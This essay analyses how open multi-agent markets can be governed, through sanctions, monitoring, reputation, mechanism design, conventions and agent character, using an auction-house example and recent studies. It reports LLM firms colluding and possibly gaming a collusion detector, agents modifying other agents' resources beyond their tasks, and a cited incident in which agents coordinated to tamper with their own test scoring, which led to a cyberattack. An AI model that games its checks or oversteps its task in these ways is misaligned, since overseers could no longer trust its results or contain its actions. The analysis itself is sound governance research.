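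The appropriate penalty depends on whether it is meant to compensate the seller or deter the buyer. Suppose A saves €80 by refusing to pay for the €300 table and buying an identical one elsewhere, and the house sells the first table to the next bidder for €280. Making A pay the seller €20 would fully compensate the seller. But A would still be €60 better off than if it had paid for the first table, so the penalty would not discourage A from doing this again.

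Finally, somebody has to apply the penalty. In Aldewereld and colleagues' scheme, a registered violation obliges an enforcing agent that belongs to the institution to act. In their example, an agent smokes in a scene where smoking is forbidden, and the enforcer must deduct 50 from the smoker's credit. They also list "repairs", actions that put the system back in order. For example, the auction house might offer the unpaid table to the next bidder, which can be worth more to the seller than the penalty.

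### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a seller can gain €40 by having a friend's agent push up the price of its table. The house catches one such seller in four and fines it. If $g$ is the gain, $p$ the probability of detection and $S$ the sanction, a seller that cares only about its average earnings will not cheat when

$$pS > g, \quad \text{so} \quad S > \frac{40}{0.25} = 160.$$

*Institutional AI: Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets via Public Governance Graphs* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) applies essentially the same condition to firms that collude, with the extra profit from collusion as the gain. The condition assumes that the seller keeps the €40 even when caught. If the house also makes the seller refund the buyer, the seller keeps the €40 only three times in four, or €30 on average, so a fine above €120 is enough.

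Mistaken fines have the opposite effect. If the house wrongly fines honest sellers with probability $q$, honesty has a cost too, and the condition becomes

$$(p-q)S > g.$$

With $q$ at 5%, the fine has to exceed €200, and an honest seller loses more than €10 per sale on average. If the house can hardly tell honest sellers from cheats, the fine it needs becomes very large, and most honest sellers would do better to sell elsewhere.

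An open system has a further problem, which is that it may be unable to collect the fine. A seller that can leave will abandon its account when the fine is larger than what it would lose by going. It would lose its deposit $D$ and the value $V$ of staying, meaning the profit it expects from future sales. The most the house can threaten is therefore $D+V$, whatever the rulebook says, and the condition becomes

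$$p(D+V) > g.$$

Suppose the deposit is €50 and the seller expects to earn another €60 at this auction house. It can lose at most €110, or €27.50 on average when the house catches one cheat in four. Cheating gains the seller €40, so it still makes €12.50 on average. Raising the fine from €160 to €1,000 would make no difference. To make cheating unprofitable, the house would have to raise the deposit above €100 or catch more than 36% of cheats.

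A seller that visits once has no future sales to lose, so its deposit alone would have to exceed €160. That is four times what it could gain by cheating and may be more than its table is worth. An agent that can return under a new name has little more to lose than this seller, because it loses only the price of the new name by leaving.

Deposits work much better against violations that are easy to detect. The house notices every unpaid bill, so $p$ is 1, and a deposit only has to exceed what the buyer could gain by not paying. Fake bids are harder to detect, and relying on deposits to deter them would shut out many honest agents on short visits. For these, the house would do better to spend money on detection or make sure it can bill the agent's owner after the agent leaves.

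### Who monitors, and who pays

Rules about checking and punishing can themselves be broken. Grossi and colleagues illustrate this with chess. A program that blocks illegal moves needs no referee. At a live tournament, players can make illegal moves, so a referee has to watch for them, and a committee may have to annul games in which the referee failed. In principle another body could supervise the committee, and so on. The chain stops only at a level where violations are impossible or where nobody punishes them.

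Grossi and colleagues thought one level of enforcement was enough for electronic institutions, because the designer would program the enforcing agents and could count on them to do their job. They added that this might change if institutions began to hire outside agents as enforcers. An auction house that asks a language model to judge whether a seller's description was misleading is already partly in that position. It chose the model and wrote the instructions, but it can't be certain what the model will decide.

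Monitoring also costs money. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) describes a scheme in which the system's members do the monitoring and pay for it. The scheme avoids relying on fines for funding because an agent can leave without paying.

Their example is a website on which agents publish posts, some of which break the rules, for instance by including copyrighted images. In each round the system picks an agent at random to submit a post, which costs one token. Other agents volunteer to check the post before it appears, and the system picks one of them. The checker earns tokens only if it finds a violation, in which case the system discards the post.

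When a fraction $b$ of posts break the rules, the reward for finding one is $1/b$ tokens. If one post in five is bad, for example, a checker earns five tokens for each bad post it finds. It therefore averages one token per check, which is the price of publishing one post.

Tokens circulate only among the members. The poster's token goes to a randomly selected member, and the checker's reward comes from another member that has enough tokens. If a central bank paid the rewards instead, chance could leave the system with too many tokens or too few. When agents have plenty of tokens, nobody bothers to check posts, and when they have too few, they can't afford to publish.

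Agents in the model volunteer whenever they hold fewer than some threshold $k$ of tokens. Alechina and colleagues prove three results about this:

- Suppose violations are accidental. If there are enough agents and they are patient enough, there is a threshold above zero at which no agent can gain more than a negligible amount by behaving differently. Members then check every post and catch every violation.
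- If agents break the rules deliberately, no equilibrium has perfect enforcement. If checkers caught every violation, nobody would attempt one. The checkers would then never earn a reward, so they would stop checking, and violations would pay again.
- Even with deliberate violations, the designer can make the rate of violations as low as it likes, provided it is above zero.

The third result works by making agents indifferent between obeying and disobeying. Let an acceptable post be worth 1 to the agent that submits it and a forbidden one $\kappa > 1$, or nothing if a checker catches it. The system checks each post with probability $1 - 1/\kappa$, so a forbidden post gets through with probability $1/\kappa$ and is worth on average

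$$\frac{1}{\kappa} \times \kappa = 1.$$

This equals the value of an acceptable post. For example, if a forbidden post is worth twice as much, the system has to check half of all posts.

The designer chooses a tolerable rate of violations $\beta^*$, say 1%, and sets the reward at $1/\beta^*$, or 100 tokens. If the observed rate $\beta$ drifts from $\beta^*$, the system changes the probability of a check to $1 - \beta^*/(\beta\kappa)$. With $\kappa = 2$, if violations rise from 1% to 2%, the system checks 75% of posts instead of 50%. Breaking the rules then earns less than obeying them, and the rate should fall again. The system needs a few violations, because without them it could not reward its monitors.

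Simulations suggest that the scheme does not need a huge number of agents. With 1,000 agents, two tokens per agent and a threshold of five, the distribution of tokens stayed close to the theoretical prediction and recovered from a very unequal start within about five rounds per agent. With 100 agents, it deviated from the prediction about ten times as much, which Alechina and colleagues thought might still be tolerable.

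New members start without tokens, so an agent can't spend a free allowance, leave and come back under another name for more. But this also means agent A might have to check several other sellers' listings before it could offer its own table. For an agent with one table to sell, this could be a bigger obstacle than a small fee.

The scheme suits only some of an auction house's rules, because it covers prohibitions on single acts and assumes that a checker who finds a violation can prove it almost instantly. It might work for a listing with a stolen photograph, but not for a pattern of suspicious bids over several weeks, which involves many acts and which the seller would dispute. Alechina and colleagues also show that groups of members can't profit by cheating together within the rules of their model, but that a single agent that wants to bring the system down can do so by lying about how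 many tokens members hold, unless the designer adds further safeguards.

Whether the monitoring is worthwhile depends on how much harm the violations do. In the accidental case, let each violation cost the system $C$ and each check cost the checker $\alpha$. Without monitoring, the average loss per post is $bC$. With monitoring, the system loses the value of the discarded posts, $b$, plus the cost of checking, $\alpha$. Monitoring is therefore worth its cost when

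$$bC > b + \alpha.$$

If one post in five is bad and a check costs a tenth of what a post is worth, each violation must do harm worth more than 1.5 posts for checking to be worthwhile. A copyright claim would easily do that much harm, but a blurry photograph of a table probably would not.

### Written rules and sanctions in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested Pierucci and colleagues' governance graph by comparing sanctions with written rules in a market run by language models. Two firms each made two products and decided every round how much of each to produce, a setup economists call Cournot competition. The price fell as their total output rose. The firms could not talk to each other, but each saw recent quantities, prices and profits and kept notes from round to round. Each aimed to maximise its long-run profit.

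Firms in such a market can collude without communicating if each makes one product and leaves the other to its rival. The experiment was modelled on an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, whose figures show why this is profitable. Each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, with the costs reversed for its rival. Each product's price was $100 minus 50 cents for every unit of it the two firms made. If each firm does the best it can given what the other produces, it makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earns about $1,444 per round. If each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, it earns $1,800, and buyers pay $70 per unit instead of about $63.

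The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the others, which gave six pairings. Each pairing played 15 times under each of three conditions, for a total of 90 runs per condition:

- With no governance, the firms simply pursued profit.
- With written rules, each firm's prompt also forbade coordinating production, dividing the market and restricting output to raise prices. It warned that regulators might monitor the firms, but no penalty ever followed.
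- With monitoring and sanctions, a program looked for signs of collusion in the public record of each round. A firm could receive a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200, and finally a temporary suspension from the market. Every round, each firm received a notice with its current status and advice on how to regain good standing.

The program did not alter the firms' decisions, so apart from suspensions this was a test of sanctioning, not prevention.

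To measure collusion, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues looked at how far the outcome departed from ordinary competition. Concentration is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares for a product, which is 0.5 when two firms share the market equally and 1 when one firm has all of it. Specialisation is the standard deviation of a firm's two quantities divided by their average, which is 0 if the firm makes equal amounts and 1 if it makes only one product. For each measure, the excess is

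$$\frac{\text{observed} - \text{competitive}}{\text{competitive}}.$$

In Lin and colleagues' market, a complete division gives an excess of about 0.86 for concentration and 2.67 for specialisation. The experimenters combined the two measures into a score from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). An excess above 0.8 for concentration or 1.5 for specialisation scored 4.

| Average per run, or share of runs | No governance | Written rules | Monitoring and sanctions |
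|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Score of 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Score of 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Excess concentration | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Excess specialisation (higher of the two firms) | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |
| Total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Sanctions lowered the average score in all six pairings. Written rules reduced the score from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played itself, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

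The threat of sanctions was not enough by itself. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it acted against at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs. A firm that worked out the deterrence condition in advance might never have been fined. In Lin and colleagues' market, dividing the products earns a firm about $356 more per round, while a 35% fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630. Collusion would therefore stop being profitable if the program caught it more than about 56% of the time, or about 26% of the time at the 75% fine rate. The models seem to have learned partly from being fined, and learning an auction house's rules this way would be expensive for an agent's owner.

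The experiment gives good evidence that monitoring, notices and sanctions together reduced collusion in this market, but weaker evidence that the sanctions were responsible. Firms in that condition also received new feedback every round, including advice to diversify across products, whereas the written rules never changed. No condition included the notices without fines, so the advice may have accounted for some of the reduction. The written rules also included an instruction for each firm to maximise its own profit, and a model could have specialised in its cheaper product to follow that instruction.

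The firms may also have learned to satisfy the detector. The program penalised concentration and specialisation, which the experimenters also used to judge the result. Both measures depend on how output is divided, not on the total. Firms could therefore improve their score by splitting the same total output more evenly between the two products, without lowering prices. The lower profits suggest that competition did increase, but part of the fall came from the fines.

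The enforcer also had unusually favourable conditions. It saw every quantity each firm produced, and there were only two firms, neither of which could leave or return under a new name. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that they left out entry and exit, and that firms might learn to stay just inside fixed thresholds. In an open market, a firm facing a fine of 100% of its profit might close its account.

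### Written rules in other tests

Abdullah X's experiment with a confidential file, described earlier, had a very different result: a detailed written rule stopped every improper transfer without any sanction. One likely reason is that the rule concerned a single act, which an agent could easily recognise before committing it, whereas market division develops over many rounds and depends on what the other firm does. The agents also had less to gain by breaking the rule, since asking for approval reduced their earnings only from 10 to 9, while a firm that refused to divide Lin and colleagues' market would give up about a fifth of its profit.

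In other tests, written instructions helped only partly. In the study by Xie and colleagues, telling committee chairs to report the limitations of witnesses' claims reduced omissions but did not eliminate them. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept slipping into its partner's role regardless of its instructions.

Neither group of agents had anything to gain by these failures, so it isn't obvious that a fine would have helped. The deterrence condition assumes an agent that compares a gain with a risk, and an agent that has forgotten which side it is on doesn't do this. For this kind of mistake, an auction house would probably do better to check messages before they take effect. For example, it could refuse a listing that omits a defect its inspector recorded, and let the seller's agent correct the listing.

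## Order without enforcement: reputation, incentives and conventions

On much of the open web, nobody has the power to block or punish violations. A sceptic could reply that agents can often manage without enforcement. Suppose agent A offers its old table for sale without an auction house. Buyers can look up how A treated earlier customers. The sale can be designed so that each buyer does best by bidding honestly. Common usage settles what "delivered" means, and A's model may keep its promises because its developer trained it to. Nobody has to write roles, watch for breaches or collect fines, and no gatekeeper turns away honest newcomers.

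The sceptic's case is stronger for the four mechanisms together than for any one alone. A second-price auction, for instance, does nothing to make a seller deliver, but a seller that wants future customers has a reason to.

### Choosing partners by their record

A seller with a bad record loses customers, so sellers have a reason to behave well even if no one can fine them. This works only if the record is true, buyers can see it, and the seller wants future business under the same name.

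In an open system two agents may deal with each other only once, so an agent can learn little about its next partner from its own experience. *Role Evolution in Open Multi-Agent Systems as an Information Source for Trust* (Hermoso, Billhardt and Ossowski, AAMAS 2010) addresses this problem with a shared component that observes the agents' interactions, groups the agents by how well they perform in different kinds of task, and publishes the groups as roles. The roles describe agents without binding them, so an agent could be listed as a good deliverer of furniture without having promised to be one. In the experiments, newcomers gained most from the shared information, presumably because established agents already had their own records to use. But somebody has to run the component, and it must be able to observe the interactions and identify the agents.

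A large test of a reputation system with no operator began in January 2026 with ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents' identities and reviews on public blockchains. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every registration and review on three blockchains up to 13 May, covering more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 reviews. The registry blocks reviews from the address that owns an agent, but not from other addresses the same owner may hold, and reviewers rarely had to show that they had dealt with the agent.

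| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fake identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents whose scores they affected | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no valid review once theirs are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The flags are based on patterns of behaviour, so some of them may be wrong. ERC-8004 was also hardly a working market yet, since only 3% to 15% of agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and a live service. With little real trade, there were few real reviews to outweigh the fakes. The low cost of a fake review is more worrying, because it would stay as low in a busy market.

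Identities in ERC-8004 are also transferable tokens, so a cheat could buy a good record instead of earning one. Even an honest record, like a certificate, goes out of date if the agent behind it changes. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that classical reputation systems such as EigenTrust, which combines ratings from across a network, assume fairly stable identities and do not deal with agents whose code is replaced.

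One remedy is to count payments instead of opinions. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 66 million payments by agents, worth $6.1 million, to link buyers with the providers they had paid. A provider's rating for a particular buyer depends on the paths of payments between them. If buyer A has paid a courier, and other customers of that courier have paid a furniture restorer, the restorer gets some credit with A. In the strictest version, the rating is a maximum flow, roughly the amount that could pass along all such paths at once if each payment were a pipe of limited width. A thousand fake customers who pay only a fake restorer add nothing to its rating for A, because no path leads from A to them.

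In simulated attacks on the ratings that 813 buyers would see, manipulation cost 20% of those buyers' total spending. It was about 23 times harder than with the usual method of recommending whatever similar buyers chose. However, the average payment in the data was about nine cents, so a fifth of a buyer's spending may be small compared with the price of a table. Most newcomers also have no past payments, so they have no paths to follow.

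### Spending a good name

An agent may also build up a real reputation in order to exploit it later. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats reputation as a kind of capital, whose value depends on how good the ratings are and how long a record supports them. A better reputation brings the agent more business, but more business also puts more money in its hands at any one time, so it has more to steal.

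In a simplified form of their comparison, let $W$ be what the agent expects to earn by continuing honestly and $W_0$ what it expects to earn after starting again with a poor or empty record. Let $\kappa$ be the direct cost of starting again and $g$ the amount it can take now. Cheating pays when

$$g + W_0 - \kappa > W.$$

Suppose a furniture dealer expects €3,000 from future sales under its present name and €1,000 under a new one, which costs €50 to set up. It would lose €2,050 by cheating its customers and starting again under the new name. It therefore does better to deliver if customers have paid €500 in advance for tables, but to disappear if they have paid €5,000. A long record is only reassuring up to a certain size of order, and buyers who look at the rating alone will not know that limit.

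Gatta and colleagues consider a stake, which works like the auction house's deposit. €3,000 would be enough to keep this dealer honest. Another option is escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's payment until the goods arrive. ERC-8183, a proposed standard for jobs between agents, has an evaluator decide whether to release or refund the payment. Both measures work well with reputation, but they are enforcement, since the evaluator does on a small scale what a court would do.

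Reputation replaces some enforcement. For small, repeated purchases it may be all that a buyer needs, and nobody has to define what a good courier must do in every situation. But it still relies on a rule that makes names or reviews costly, as payments do in Anduin. Reid and colleagues would instead bind each agent to a human principal, so that the system can disregard endorsements that all trace back to one person.

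### Rules of exchange that reward honesty

Incentive design, which economists call mechanism design, means choosing the rules of an exchange so that agents pursuing their own interests produce the result the designer wants. A standard example is the sealed-bid second-price auction. Each buyer submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

Let $v$ be what the table is worth to A, $b$ its bid and $m$ the highest bid from anyone else. Leaving ties aside, A's gain is

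$$
\begin{cases}
v - m & \text{if } b > m,\\
0 & \text{if } b < m.
\end{cases}
$$

A's bid determines whether it wins but does not affect the price it pays. If A bids more than $v$, the only difference is that it also wins when $m$ lies between $v$ and its bid $b$, and then it pays more than the table is worth to it. If A bids less than $v$, the only difference is that it may lose a table it would gladly have bought at price $m$. So A can never do better than to bid exactly $v$, whatever the other bidders do.

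This suits an open system well because the auction house does not need to know A's goals or reasoning, and A does not need to guess who the other bidders are. However, A must still be able to work out what the table is worth to it, which is hard when A's budget depends on an old table that has not sold yet.

The proof also assumes that the winner pays. An agent that doesn't intend to pay can bid a million euros and win every sale, so the auction needs a deposit or some other way to make bids binding. Somebody must also make sure that the price is the second-highest genuine bid. Suppose the table is worth €320 to A and the other bids are €300 and €240. A should pay €300, but the seller could have a friend bid €319, or a dishonest auctioneer could invent that bid. The auction also doesn't make the seller deliver the table.

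Collusion is a further problem. The second-price rule removes the reason to lie about one's own bid, but in one respect it makes collusion easier. Suppose the bidder at €300 agrees to stay out in return for a share of the savings. A bids €320 as before and now pays only €240, so the two have €60 to divide at the seller's expense. A's partner gains nothing by breaking the agreement during the auction, because it would have to bid above €320 for a table it values at €300. If winners paid their own bids, A would have to bid just over €240 to benefit from the deal, and its partner could then win the table by bidding slightly more.

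Incentive design may not be an alternative to enforcement. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the police and the courts as examples of institutions that change people's incentives, and a fine for non-payment does the same. In the narrower sense of choosing a pricing rule, incentive design removes the need for certain norms. For example, an auction house with a second-price rule doesn't need to require sincere bids, but it still has to enforce payment, delivery and the pricing rule itself.

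### Conventions that nobody imposes

Some conventions need neither a designer nor a penalty. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) showed that language-model agents can form them on their own. Two agents at a time each chose a name, usually from a list of ten letters, without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five interactions and did not know that it belonged to a larger group.

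Most experiments used 24 agents, all running on the same model. The researchers tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, and every population settled on a single name. For all but the oldest model, this took no more than about 15 rounds. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

When choosing between two names, agents that showed no initial preference still tended as a group to settle on a particular one. This happened because they reacted differently to the same pattern of successes and failures depending on the name involved. An operator who tested each agent separately would not have detected this bias.

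The researchers then added a committed minority of agents that always used the rival name. Once this minority was large enough, everyone else switched. The size required ranged from 2% of the population (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which name was established. In populations running on Llama 3.1, agents gave up the name they were less inclined to settle on even when no committed agents were present.

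Passaro, Flint and colleagues extended this to populations of 1,000 to 100,000 in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026). They recorded how four models respond to each possible memory, then simulated agents that respond in the same way. They also gave each agent a fixed set of contacts, with a few agents having far more than the rest. In a population of 10,000 on the most unequal network, the median minority needed was 3% when it consisted of the best-connected agents, 16% for random agents and 35% for the worst-connected.

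When anyone may enter, an attacker does not need to win over existing members and can simply bring its own. If a system has $N$ members and the threshold is a fraction $p$, the number of new agents $n$ has to satisfy

$$\frac{n}{N+n} \ge p, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge \frac{pN}{1-p}.$$

To reach a threshold of 35% in a system with 10,000 members, an attacker would have to add about 5,400 agents. The highest of the three thresholds probably applies at first, because newcomers have few contacts. If the attacker's agents become well connected by trading often, about 310 might be enough. These figures are rough because the experiments did not let agents come and go during a run, and the thresholds varied widely around the medians used here. But where an attacker can create new names freely, adding even 5,400 agents is not very difficult.

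A convention that looks secure may also fall in stages. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found that a committed group could sometimes move a population to an intermediate convention and then to its real target, with fewer agents than moving it directly would take. But fewer than 10% of the routes through one intermediate convention reduced the total number of committed agents needed. In populations running on a DeepSeek model, 3% of agents could shift one convention to another, while the reverse change took more than 63%. A convention's survival of one challenge is therefore weak evidence that it will survive the next.

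Sellers at the auction might want everyone to read prices as excluding delivery. If enough of their agents always wrote prices that way, other agents might come to read all prices that way, without anyone breaking a rule. But buyers would have a reason to resist, whereas the agents in the experiments had no stake in which name they settled on. The experiments also used models that were small or old by late 2026, and each population ran on a single model.

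Conventions work because each agent wants to do what the others do. They can settle matters such as the currency of prices or the meaning of "delivered", which need little enforcement anyway. A buyer has no such reason to pay for a table, since it gains by keeping its money whether or not other buyers pay. Agents may also coordinate in an orderly way on something the operator never wanted. Passaro and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents organised joint projects to tamper with the scoring of their own test, which led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

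An auction house can easily protect its useful conventions by publishing them as definitions, so that a newcomer learns what "delivered" means from the rulebook rather than from whoever is most active that week. Without a rulebook, the auction house has to protect them by limiting how many agents one owner can bring in.

### Agents that adapt to strangers

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building an agent that can cooperate with partners it has never met, without any agreement in advance. In "open" ad hoc teamwork, partners may also join or leave during the task. The agent typically starts with a list of possible partner types, infers a partner's type from its behaviour, and chooses and adjusts its plan to match.

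Suppose A needs a courier and knows from experience that reliable couriers confirm a collection time 90% of the time, while unreliable ones do so 30% of the time. It begins by thinking the two types equally likely. After a new courier has confirmed two collections in a row, the probability that it is reliable is

$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.9^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.9.$$

A can now give the courier more work if the evidence is favourable, or plan around its weaknesses if it is not. Two agents that can adjust to each other in this way would not need some detailed rules, such as a norm about which of them proposes the collection time.

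But a thief would also have confirmed both times. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists three key assumptions of ad hoc teamwork: the agents have not coordinated beforehand, the agent does not control its teammates, and the teammates behave collaboratively. An open market meets the first two but not the third. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) notes that the vast majority of existing work gives all agents a common reward. It instead studies partners whose goals may differ.

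Even among cooperative agents, coordination in such changing teams remains what *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) calls a critical and unsolved challenge. Better adaptation would mainly help with honest misunderstandings. To protect itself against partners with opposing goals, A would still need a way to refuse them or some security for its table.

### Agents of good character

Perhaps developers could make the agents themselves considerate. The most optimistic evidence comes from *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which studied a team version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A single agent trained to cooperate spread cooperative behaviour to untrained agents just by talking to them. If this holds in real markets, an operator could add a few cooperative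 agents to its system and leave strangers' agents unrestricted. But an open system also admits badly behaved agents, which may be able to persuade others in the same way.

How considerate an entrant is depends heavily on its model and the situation. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) divides models into "adaptive egoists" and "altruistic optimizers". Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models were altruistic optimizers and reached the best result for the whole system even when they could not communicate. About half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's actions were altruistic. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, whose tests also included Gemini models, reports that recent models consistently chose the selfish action in dilemmas played only once, whether or not they reasoned first. An auction with many one-time visitors looks more like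 these single-round dilemmas.

The owner's interests also matter. Instructions or training that make a model more considerate help only if its provider and user choose to use them, and the same is true of training a model to keep to a role.

Still, good character can help where enforcement cannot. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) starts from the theory of incomplete contracts, which deals with agreements that cannot foresee and distinguish every relevant situation. It proves that in such cases some welfare is lost that no common mechanism can recover. As part of the answer, it proposes prosocial agents, which give weight to other agents' welfare as well as their own.

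For example, suppose that A's courier breaks down on the way to collect the table and A is out of contact. Keeping the table for another day would cost the seller €5. Sometimes this would save A €40, and sometimes it would do A no good. The seller's agent can tell which, but the auction house cannot. A rule that sellers must always wait wastes €5 in some cases, and a rule that they never have to wait loses €40 in others. A seller's agent that gives A's welfare a weight of $\lambda$ relative to its own would wait in the useful cases whenever

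$$40\lambda > 5, \quad \text{that is, when } \lambda > \tfrac{1}{8}.$$

So it needs to care about A only an eighth as much as it cares about its owner. The auction house gets a better result than either rule could produce, but it cannot count on every seller's agent to care even that much.

Agents can also break rules to be considerate. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes agents that do one another favours outside the intended workflow, such as changing a resource to help with another agent's task. When the experimenters told agents to send requests for favours only to an administrator, the direct requests stopped, but the agents that owned the resources still acted on requests they saw in a shared channel. When the experimenters told agents to edit only what their own task required, the favours stopped, and the owners still completed all of their own tasks.

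An auction house with an obliging warehouse agent could have the same trouble. If A explained that its owner had guests coming and no table, the agent might release the table before A had paid. The auction house would need to tell the agent to release only goods that buyers have paid for. Having the software keep the door locked until payment would be safer still.

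## What autonomy is and what restrictions take from it

Autonomy is an agent's capacity to decide for itself. If a warehouse door stays locked until the buyer pays, the warehouse agent loses a little autonomy because it can no longer decide whether to open the door before then. Autonomy covers several capacities, and a rule can remove one without affecting the others.

An agent may choose its means of reaching a goal. If agent A wants a table, it can bid early, bid late or wait for another sale. It may also choose its goals, for example by deciding that a desk would suit its owner better. It may also choose whether to accept a norm, such as a rule that winners must pay within an hour.

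*Normative Agent Reasoning in Dynamic Societies* (López y López, Luck and d'Inverno, 2004) treats an agent as autonomous if it chooses its own goals. In this framework every agent has capabilities and goals, but only an autonomous agent has motivations, which are preferences that lead it to adopt some goals and create others. A program that always bids one euro more than the last bidder pursues a goal well but has no motivations, so it isn't autonomous in this sense. An agent with motivations can also weigh a norm against its goals and decide to break the norm.

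The auction house's restrictions affect these capacities differently:

| Restriction | Choice of means | Choice of goals | Choice whether to accept the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software blocks bids below the current price | Loses one option | Unaffected | Lost, since A cannot break the norm |
| A buyer that does not pay owes €100 | Keeps every option, but one costs more | Unaffected | Kept, at a price |
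| Buyers must aim to complete their purchases | Mostly unaffected | Gains a goal that A did not choose | Kept, unless the house enforces the objective |
| Entrants must hand over their source code | Unaffected at first | Unaffected at first | Unaffected at first |

Blocking bids below the current price restricts agent A very little, because those bids could not win anyway. A fine formally leaves all of A's options open, but if A's owner could not possibly pay it, the fine restricts A almost as much as a block would.

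The demand for source code is harder to classify because it forbids nothing. If a seller learns from the code that A will pay up to €320, A loses most of its bargaining power, even though it keeps all its choices. The house could also use the code to admit only agents that are unable to break its rules. A's owner would then have to remove the relevant choices before A reached the auction.

Rules can also let an agent do more. As Noriega and colleagues point out, they reduce uncertainty and simplify decisions. A can sell its table to a stranger partly because the house makes the stranger pay.

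### Accepting a norm

Rosaria Conte, Cristiano Castelfranchi and colleagues argued in the 1990s that an autonomous agent should adopt norms voluntarily. According to López y López and colleagues, this work mostly describes when an agent should reject a norm. An agent has grounds to do so if the issuer is not an authority, has exceeded its powers, or has no authority over that agent. It also has grounds if the circumstances are wrong for such a norm, if the norm serves the authority's personal interest, or if nobody intended the norm to benefit the group.

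These tests protect the agent as well as its independence. Suppose A wins a table at auction and then receives a message from a thief that reads "All buyers must now pay into this new account". A would send the money if it accepted every norm it read, but not if it first checked who had issued the norm. The auction house therefore also has a reason to want visitors that can refuse instructions.

López y López and colleagues think some of the grounds for adopting a norm are too broad. A business makes most of its rules so that its owner can earn a profit, yet employees adopt them for as long as they want to keep their jobs. An agent may also be unable to tell whose interest a norm serves. They propose simpler conditions for adopting a new norm. The norm must apply to the agent, the agent must not have adopted it already, a recognised authority must have issued it, and the agent must have a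 reason to stay in the system.

### Joining, complying and leaving

An agent that is free to choose has to decide first whether to enter. López y López and colleagues have it compare what the system's norms would do for its goals with what they would do against them. Let $G$ be the agent's goals and $M$ its motivations. Let $C$ be the contributions it would receive, such as other members' duty to pay, and let $R$ be its own responsibilities. The agent joins if

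$$imp(M, benefit(G, C)) \ge imp(M, hinder(G, R)).$$

Here $benefit$ picks out the goals that the contributions help, $hinder$ picks out those that the responsibilities obstruct, and $imp$ gives the importance of a set of goals. López y López and colleagues leave open how an agent should calculate importance. For a simple illustration, suppose that importance is a number and that the numbers add up:

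| A's goal | Importance | Effect of the house's norms |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the old table | 5 | Helped by buyers' duty to pay |
| Get a new table | 4 | Helped by sellers' duty to deliver |
| Keep its cash until the old table sells | 6 | Obstructed by A's duty to pay within an hour |
| Keep its owner's budget secret | 4 | Obstructed only if the house demands the source code |

Without the demand for source code, the norms help goals worth 9 and obstruct one worth 6, so A joins. Adding the demand raises the total worth of the obstructed goals to 10, so A stays away.

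Joining does not commit the agent to complying. An agent that has adopted a norm may still reject it when it comes into force. Once the agent has decided, it has to bring its goals into line with the decision:

$$G' = (G \cup N) \setminus (H \cup B \cup P)$$

The agent's new set of goals $G'$ includes $N$, the goals set by the norms it intends to obey. It excludes $H$, the goals that obedience obstructs; $B$, the goals that rewards will satisfy without further effort; and $P$, the goals the agent gives up by accepting punishment for rejecting other norms.

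Suppose A wins a table for €300, finds an identical one elsewhere for €220, and would lose a €100 deposit by not paying. If A obeys, it takes on the goal of paying €300 and gives up the goal of buying the cheaper table. If it refuses, it keeps that goal but loses the deposit, spending €320 in total. Obeying is therefore €20 cheaper, but A might reasonably refuse if its owner has guests coming tonight and only the other seller can deliver today. López y López and colleagues assume that punishment always follows a violation, so an agent that expected to escape it would break norms more often than their model suggests.

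An agent may also decide without comparing particular gains and losses. Luck, d'Inverno and López y López (2002), in *Constraining autonomy through norms*, proposed a set of strategies for deciding about norms and simulated their effects on individual agents and whole societies. The simplest possible strategies include obeying every norm, obeying only norms that carry a punishment, obeying only those that carry a reward, and obeying none. A fine would have no effect on an agent that considers only rewards, and the auction house can't see which strategy a visitor uses.

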